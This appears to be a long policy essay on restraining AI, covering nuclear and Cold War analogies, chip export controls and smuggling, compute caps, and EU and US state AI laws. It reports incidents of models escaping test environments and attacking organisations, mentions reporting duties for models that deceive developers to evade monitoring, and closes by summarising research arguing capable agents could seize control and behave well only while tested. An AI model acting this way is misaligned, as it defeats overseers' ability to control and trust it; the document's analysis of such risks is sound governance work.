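A lasting cap on the capability of new models would restore Kennan's assumption, because defences could catch up once the threat stopped growing. The cap would have to bind every developer able to exceed it, including those abroad. If governments set it as a limit on training compute, they would also have to keep lowering the limit, because more efficient training would soon let developers exceed the intended capability without using more compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated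 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's performance in four years with one sixty-fourth of the compute.

Slowing AI development is easier than capping it, but it achieves less. Suleyman writes, in a passage Mitcham and Fuchs quote, that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". In Kennan's theory, delay itself did much to weaken the Soviet Union. With AI, delay helps only if somebody uses the time to improve the defences. Otherwise, everyone faces the same problem a year later.

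The assumption would also hold if defences improved faster than the systems they guard against. One way to attempt this is to give defenders new capabilities first. War on the Rocks mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model initially went only to trusted users so that they could patch weaknesses in their software. Such a head start helps if it lasts longer than it takes to install the repairs, and if defenders get one with each new generation of models. This seems achievable for a large software company, which can send out an update within days. It's less plausible for a hospital with old equipment, or for defence against a new biological weapon, where people would have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine.

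*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety sometimes increases the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the model, the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. If real developers behave this way, a government that pays for better defences may also have to stop companies from using the whole safety gain to deploy sooner.

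AI progress has not stalled so far, but it might for lack of money, electricity or ideas. The passage of time would then help the defenders even without any policy.

### Does every important technology spread?

Suleyman doubts containment on historical grounds. *The Coming Wave* argues that useful technologies become cheaper and better and then spread almost everywhere, whatever anyone does to stop them. Printing presses spread across Europe within fifty years of Gutenberg's first, and cars went from a luxury to an ordinary possession. Suleyman lists many failed attempts at resistance. A medieval pope tried to ban the crossbow, Elizabeth I refused to support a knitting machine that threatened existing trades, and the Luddites smashed textile machinery. The Ottoman authorities kept Arabic-script printing out of Istanbul until the 1720s, and Japan closed itself to most foreign contact for more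 than two centuries.

Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception. Only nine states have them, no one has used them in war since 1945, and South Africa gave its weapons up. He credits this to the enormous cost and difficulty of building a bomb, the fear of retaliation, and decades of work on treaties. He calls the exception partial because there have also been many accidents and near misses. He expects AI to be harder to contain because it is cheap to use, improves quickly and has applications nearly everywhere.

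Mitcham and Fuchs object that professional historians would find the metaphor of a wave simplistic. Particular firms and governments decided to buy, copy or subsidise each of Suleyman's technologies, and some could have decided otherwise, but the metaphor presents the spread of technology as a natural force that people can only ride or drown in. Mitcham and Fuchs also note that the "we" who must contain AI is sometimes Suleyman and his co-author, sometimes engineers, sometimes the West and sometimes all of humanity. Suleyman concedes that no "functional 'we'" exists yet and proposes to build one through popular movements. Mitcham and Fuchs wonder whether his confidence in such remedies is "pessimism aversion", his own term for the habit of avoiding bad news.

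The historical argument has two further problems. First, people call a technology foundational only after it has spread, so a list of foundational technologies will contain few that anyone stopped. A fairer list would include human reproductive cloning, which many countries banned before anyone had managed it. Second, some of Suleyman's examples of failed containment include very long delays. Ottoman restrictions kept one kind of printing out of Istanbul for more than 250 years after Gutenberg. His cases support the claim that a valuable technology usually spreads eventually, but they don't show that nobody can delay it for twenty years. A delay of that length might be enough if people used it to improve their defences.

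### What the nuclear record offers

Most proposals for international control of AI borrow from the history of nuclear weapons and do not use Kennan. Hatz reviewed 43 works that borrow from this history and sorted them into four subjects: the early history of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons against critics who say the two are too different. She argues that researchers mostly use it for purposes that do not require close similarity. One purpose is to borrow terms, such as deterrence and stability, for describing competition between states. Another is to draw warnings from history. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues,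 whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and expect rivals to see AI proposals that lock in one country's lead in the same way. The third purpose is to make radical ideas for AI easier to discuss by showing that statesmen once considered an equally radical plan.

This defence is persuasive for research, but politicians and executives usually want more than a vocabulary. Altman has called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. People who want to copy the agency need to believe that the nuclear system worked. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison count American leadership in avoiding nuclear war and slowing the spread of the bomb among the country's most significant achievements.

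An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which the news site Minval carried in Russian, disputes this account. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are only nine. But the essay attributes much of the difference to causes other than treaties and inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan stopped after the United States pressed them hard, threatening to end military support and promising protection. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to build the bomb anyway. The essay also argues that the superpowers avoided nuclear war partly by luck, above all during the Cuban crisis.

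Air strikes and military guarantees account for some of the best-known successes in containing nuclear weapons, so a version for AI that excludes military means can't expect the same record. It would also take time. McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments needed about 25 years to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force. The resulting system used the instruments that states were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones, according to Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*.

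The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Incidents in which models escaped their test environments alarmed Washington, but they were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage.

### Material, ownership and use

Nuclear material is easier to trace than the components of AI. Every additional bomb needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make one. McNamara suggests that governments could track AI chips in a similar way. The comparison works reasonably well for training a model, which takes large numbers of chips, but badly afterwards, because weights are easy to copy. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling compute, accept this limit and add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are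 not radioactive. Running many copies at once still takes many chips, so controlling hardware can limit how many copies of a leaked model someone runs, even when it can't undo the leak.

The second difference is ownership. Governments built nuclear weapons and keep them under guard, whereas private companies build the leading AI models and earn money by distributing them widely. War on the Rocks notes that an American president who can order a nuclear launch was at least elected and can be impeached, while AI executives answer to investors. Private ownership makes a treaty harder to negotiate, because the governments that sign it do not directly control the technology. But a government can regulate companies in its own territory, a form of control it lacks over a foreign state. This supports the argument in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) that governing AI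 at home is both more urgent and harder than creating international frameworks.

Breadth of use is probably the most serious obstacle. Under the bargain that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, countries could have nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they gave up using it for weapons. They could keep their power stations and medical isotopes while inspectors watched for a small number of suspicious activities. Peaceful and harmful uses are harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model, because the same system may help one user repair software flaws and another exploit them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls policy based on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed, chiefly for this reason. McNamara draws a more modest conclusion, that governments should begin with narrow military uses, where they have a better chance of agreeing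 on what to forbid. Such an agreement would not cover most of the civilian industry.

### Engagement and restraint

Some writers draw on the Cold War to argue against containing China. Wright (2023), in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, argues that AI requires a change in foreign policy as large as the one Kennan's "X" article introduced, but towards engagement. He thinks the United States should reverse its slide towards a second cold war and bring China into an international effort to guide the technology. He is closer to Lippmann, who wanted to negotiate with Moscow, than to Kennan. His argument is strongest where both governments face the same danger, such as a system neither can control, and weaker where one hopes to use AI against the other.

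In *The AI Trilemma*, an interview about his book on AI, Mallaby suggests that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI programme might even be stabilising, because the only atomic bombs ever used in war were dropped while the United States had a monopoly on them. A single case is weak evidence, and this one came at the end of a world war. The threat of retaliation also deters governments better than it deters criminals with a downloaded model, or the model itself.

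In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen want to separate vital interests from lesser ones, as Kennan did, though they do not discuss him. They argue that Chinese AI would matter to American security only if it threatened the homeland, which nuclear deterrence already protects. By "restraint" they mean fewer military commitments abroad, which they combine with lighter regulation of AI companies at home. They treat AI as a source of national power and say little about a system that might endanger the country that built it.

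They also doubt that the United States can use trade restrictions against China without suffering consequences itself. China controls 98 percent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and processes 90 percent of rare earth minerals. During a recent trade dispute, it imposed export controls on critical minerals, then withdrew them.

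## Can control of chips, cloud access and money restrain AI?

Efforts to restrain AI by economic means usually start with compute. Frontier developers also need data, algorithms and good engineers, but researchers publish many of the algorithms, and data crosses borders easily. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that, unlike enriched uranium, they can also have built-in locks. A modern phone holds a secret cryptographic key that helps it reject unapproved software and makes it useless to a thief, and AI chips can have the same feature.

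Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their circuits. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three manufacturers. A handful of cloud companies own many of the computers built with these chips and rent out time on them. The US government has some power over every stage, partly because it claims authority over foreign products made with American technology.

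### How the measures work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may buy controlled chips. It scores each chip by "total processing performance", or TPP, which combines how many operations the chip can perform per second with their numerical precision. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of compute, scores about 16,000. An exporter needs a licence to send such a chip to China. Officials either consider each application on its merits or start from a "presumption of denial", under which they nearly always refuse.

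A licence controls where a chip goes, but not who uses it. An investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) said that a chip can legally be in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen uses it remotely.

BIS tried to close this gap with a rule released on 16 November 2026. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's guide, suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company whose ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. BIS expects suppliers to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't tell them, BIS will presume the suppliers knew of a prohibited use.

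The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts this threshold at about 750 H100s. Even at full speed, 750 H100s would need about four years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California, so the limit looks low enough to prevent serious training. However, it applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected buildings. Those chips would be poorly suited to training a large model together, because training requires them to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, but they could run one perfectly well.

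Location checks are a way to detect smuggled chips. A monitoring station sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the station times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a station in Singapore gets the reply within five milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look more distant, but can't make it look closer without stealing the key.

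The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way of tracking exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

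On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made its own tracking software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) operating outside the United States. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under Export Controls* (2026). It covers just over 100,000 chips so far, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse it.

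Finding a smuggled chip does not stop it from working. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Aguirre describes a finer-grained version, in which a licence covers a fixed number of operations and the chip stops when they run out. He thinks software updates could add some of these functions to existing chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install them.

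Governments have done less to restrict AI developers' funding. Since January 2025 US Treasury rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. These rules probably matter less than the chip controls, because Chinese developers can raise capital at home. Lenders may have more influence over data centres, which are often built with heavy borrowing. The law firm Katten advises lenders to check for export-control problems before lending and to treat violations as a default, which would let them demand early repayment. An insurer could refuse to cover a data centre that had not passed a security audit. But the richest developers can pay for their own data centres and go without insurance.

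### The American controls on China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover them. The agency added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. In January 2025 it set out extra customer checks for companies that manufacture and package chips. By then, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had obtained chips from TSMC through another company.

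Policy then loosened. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that had extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

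The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions in January. Officials would review H200 applications case by case. Sales of any chip model to China could not exceed half of that model's sales to American users. An independent American laboratory had to test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

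By the end of May, BIS had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, according to congressional records covered in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, although both are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three unnamed people who said the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

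Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had reached China by May and that a Commerce official described shipments in July as very few. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. The conditions made exporting difficult, and Beijing was reportedly reluctant to let companies buy. Beijing's reluctance may therefore partly explain why few chips seem to have arrived even after the US weakened its control.

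By late 2026 Washington was tightening the rules again, after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling. The November rule also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient had an American parent. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. They were the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months; and the Match Act, which would further restrict chipmaking equipment, including ASML's. None had yet become law.

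### How many chips got through?

Estimates of chip smuggling vary enormously, partly because they measure different things. C4ADS, an American non-profit, counts transactions it finds in procurement and trade records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold to China*, C4ADS traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, and only 56 chips through Chinese research institutions in about half a year. Shell companies were a larger channel than either. Such counts are minimums, because competent smugglers leave few records.

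*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, although customs figures also differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third country. $3 billion would buy about 80,000 H100 chips if a server with eight of them costs about $300,000.

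Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China through all routes by the end of 2025, according to A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026). That could be a third of China's computing capacity. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, so the estimate supports the claim that smuggling is large but gives only a rough idea of how large.

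The research firm SemiAnalysis models how many chips factories make and where they go, and concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause of Jensen Huang's departure* converts this into 1.5 million chips if each draws 1,000 watts, or 2.1 million at 700 watts. SemiAnalysis has not published its own conversion, and the chip count would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling and the rest of the server.

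Criminal cases show how the smuggling may work. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $510 million worth of servers to China. They allege that the defendants moved identification labels onto substitute servers to deceive auditors. Nvidia says the diversion found by authorities and journalists is insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. That may be true of the cases found so far, but they don't show how much diversion has gone undetected.

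Chinese companies also rent a lot of compute legally. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. He estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

### Did the controls buy time?

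The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated China's compute by adding up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the institute's total as 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026, about a million of them abroad. The institute forecasts 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips still providing about 65 percent. On these figures, the H200s that BIS approved would have increased China's compute by almost a fifth.

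The same study puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, then measures how long ago the best American model reached the score of the best Chinese one. In October 2025 it used the same index to estimate that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's seven-month and three-month figures are hard to reconcile because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so neither is likely to be accurate to within a month or two. Developers can also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

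Still, China's lag is shorter than its shortage of compute would suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a developer using the same algorithms with a sixteenth of the compute would be about 13 months behind, roughly twice the measured lag.

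Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may explain part of the difference. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, which Beijing denies. National compute totals may also be misleading, because several American companies split their country's compute among competing projects.

People who think the controls bought time can cite Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who told AFP that Chinese developers still train on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Companies would be unlikely to pay smugglers for these chips if they could buy equivalents at home. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will together have less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia supplies worldwide. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in 2024.

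Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that export controls help his Chinese competitors by keeping Nvidia out of their market. Huawei now says its next training chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Beijing also discourages purchases of American chips that Washington is willing to allow, which suggests that China values independence more than a short-term gain in compute. If China succeeds in replacing American chips with its own, the United States will have less leverage over Chinese AI development.

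Both readings can be true, because a shortage hurts immediately while a chip industry takes many years to build. China was subsidising its chipmakers long before 2022, so the controls did not start that effort, but they gave companies that preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei. The evidence to late 2026 suggests that the controls bought time, though probably months rather than years. Nobody can measure how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them. If Huawei solves its memory problem, Huang's argument will look much stronger.

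### Why a fixed cap erodes

Export controls are meant to keep one country behind, whereas a cap on compute would limit everyone. Aguirre proposes a maximum of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. The second limit is about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Developers would report any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

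Aguirre proposes that the American government first ask companies to halt larger training runs. It would then require registration and hardware controls, and negotiate with China and other chipmaking countries to create an international agency that could raise or lower the cap. His accounting rules also cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, by counting the compute used for both towards the small model's total.

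As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed cap on compute restrains AI less. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, the cap allows *g*^*t* times as much effective compute after *t* years. After three years, that is 27 times as much if efficiency triples each year, and 216 times as much if it increases sixfold each year. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by the same number.

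| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the rate comes from | Effective compute admitted after three years | Cap needed by then to match 10^27 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Ho and Besiroglu, slow end | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2.5 times | Aguirre, citing image recognition | 16 times | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| 2.8 times | Ho and Besiroglu, central estimate | 23 times | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | Illustration | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^25 |
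| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 64 times | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 5.3 times | Ho and Besiroglu, fast end | 147 times | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | Illustration | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^24 |

Ho, Besiroglu and their colleagues fitted a statistical model to the published results of language models, and the table converts their halving times into yearly rates. Dario Amodei offered his figure as a guess in a January 2025 essay on export controls, though as head of Anthropic he can see unpublished work. Efficiency also may not improve equally at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the historical gain to improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a developer working far below the cap would benefit less than the table implies.

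This uncertainty would make a falling cap hard to set. If efficiency improved sixfold a year rather than threefold, the cap would have to be eight times lower after three years. A regulator who overestimated progress would forbid harmless work, and one who underestimated it would allow models the cap was supposed to prevent. Regulators would therefore need to measure efficiency regularly, including gains from methods that companies keep secret, and have the authority to lower the cap without negotiating a new treaty each time.

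They would also have to watch many more people. Training a model with 10^27 operations takes 100,000 H100s about four months at full speed. After three years of progress, 3,700 H100s could produce an equivalent model in the same time, or about 460 at the faster rate. That is fewer than BIS now allows a data centre to provide to a Chinese customer without a licence.

Aguirre also cites a fall of about 30 percent a year in the cost of a given level of chip performance. If this continued alongside a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.3 million in three years. A cap that at first restricted a few giant companies would soon have to restrict universities and ordinary businesses. Aguirre admits that his cap will become harder to maintain and may lose its relevance, but he thinks the time gained would be worth it.

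### Open weights and the cost of running a model

Controls on training come too late for a model whose weights are already public, because anyone can download it without needing the compute that produced it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights, but it exempted published ones. Aguirre wants open-weight models to meet the same safety standards as other models before release, and wants regulators to assume that users will remove every safeguard they can.

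Running a model takes far less compute than training it. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training data, while running the model takes two per parameter for every token it reads or writes. The compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore let it process 45 trillion, far more than one user needs. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a reply of 1,000 tokens, which an H100 chip could theoretically perform in a fifth of a second. In practice the reply takes longer, but a single server can run the model.

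Chip controls still matter for large-scale use, especially since many recent models use extra compute to work through hard problems. A government that restricts new chips can make it harder for a company to offer a leaked model to millions of customers, or for an attacker to run a very large number of agents at once. It has much less power over a criminal who needs only one copy to look for flaws in a bank's software. Metered chips might help once they have replaced the ones already in private hands.

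## Can law restrain AI through the companies that build it?

A court can order a company to test a model, pay for the damage it does or take it off sale, and the company's managers will usually obey because they have money, offices and reputations to lose. A court can't fine or imprison the model itself, so law restrains an AI system only while somebody controls the system and a court can reach that person.

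Law can restrain an AI system through its developer only if authorities can reach the developer and the developer controls the system. Most leading models meet this condition because their developers are large companies with customers in many countries. The European Union's AI Act also requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union whom officials can deal with. The condition fails for stolen weights and for open weights that people have already downloaded. It would fail completely for a system that had copied itself onto computers its developer did not control.

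Legislators have four main tools for restraining AI companies. They can require companies to get a licence before training or releasing a model, make them hire outside auditors, hold them liable for harm even if they were careful, or let officials order a model off the market. The laws that existed by late 2026 use these tools sparingly and rely mostly on disclosure requirements backed by fines.

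### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, must also test their models for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt them from these duties. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

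The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission first used these powers in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission asked some developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. It asked more than 30 others, which had not published summaries of their training data, to explain how they were complying.

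In October the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* repeats a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal proceedings might open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information.

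The case would test a weak point in the act, which exempts some research and testing before release. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research. If that argument fails, European law will do little to restrain a model in the months before release, when its developer understands it least.

Any case could take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years, by which time the model would be long obsolete.

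The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed only part of the act. Many people wrongly describe it as a postponement of the whole act. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts start in August 2028. High-risk systems already in use by then will generally escape the duties unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus left in place the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

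It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell or use such systems in the Union. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. This is the clearest case of European law forbidding a kind of AI system outright, but the ban depends on what the system produces, not on how capable it is.

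### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Goodwin (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws use California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that all three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based.

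| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for systemic-risk models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026; requests for information sent |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
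| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a filed disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Disclosure filing from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

The New York and Illinois penalties could not yet apply in 2026. California's could, but the state's first summary of reported incidents is not due until 2027, so outsiders have had little official evidence of how its act works. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law both expressly deny private citizens a right to sue under them.

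Legislators weakened these laws before they took effect. A California Legislature analysis records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. New York reduced its maximum penalties by 90 percent, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also dropped a provision in the original bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

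Under the narrowed definitions in all three states, a developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the event causes a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face hurt nobody, so these laws probably would not have required a report unless the agents met the conditions about deception.

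The state laws also face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't repeal state laws by itself, but it makes their future less certain.

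### Permission before training or release

A licensing law puts the burden of proof on the company, which must satisfy officials that an activity is safe before starting it. Under a disclosure law, the company may act unless officials find a violation. Aguirre wants licensing for the most capable systems, whose developers would have to give "extensive safety and controllability guarantees" before building them.

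New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This falls short of licensing, because the statement only has to give names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law allows the state to refuse it because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. China comes closer to licensing, because companies there must pass a security assessment and register many chatbots before offering them to the public. Its reviewers focus heavily on political content, so the system is better evidence that a government can hold back a release than that it can recognise a dangerous model.

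A government could require a licence before a model is trained or before it is released, but both have drawbacks. Before training, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so officials have to judge by its size, its training method and the developer's record. Before release, they can test the finished model, but the developer may already have been using it internally for months. A serious licensing scheme would probably need both stages, and regulators would need to know what evidence of safety to ask for. Researchers don't agree on what evidence would be enough for the most capable systems.

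*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 *Science* article by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, concludes that no test would be enough for one kind of system, the "long-term planning agent", which is designed to choose plans by how well they are likely to serve a goal over a long period. If developers train such an agent by reinforcement learning, it learns to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. People can switch the agent off or change its reward, so a sufficiently capable agent could expect to earn more by taking that power away from them.

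Testing would not reliably reveal this. A clever agent may recognise that a test gives it no real chance to seize control and behave well until it gets one, while a test that does give it a real chance is itself dangerous. Cohen and his co-authors therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and control the resources needed to make them. These include large pretrained models that somebody could turn into such an agent fairly cheaply. Developers would have to report them to a regulator.

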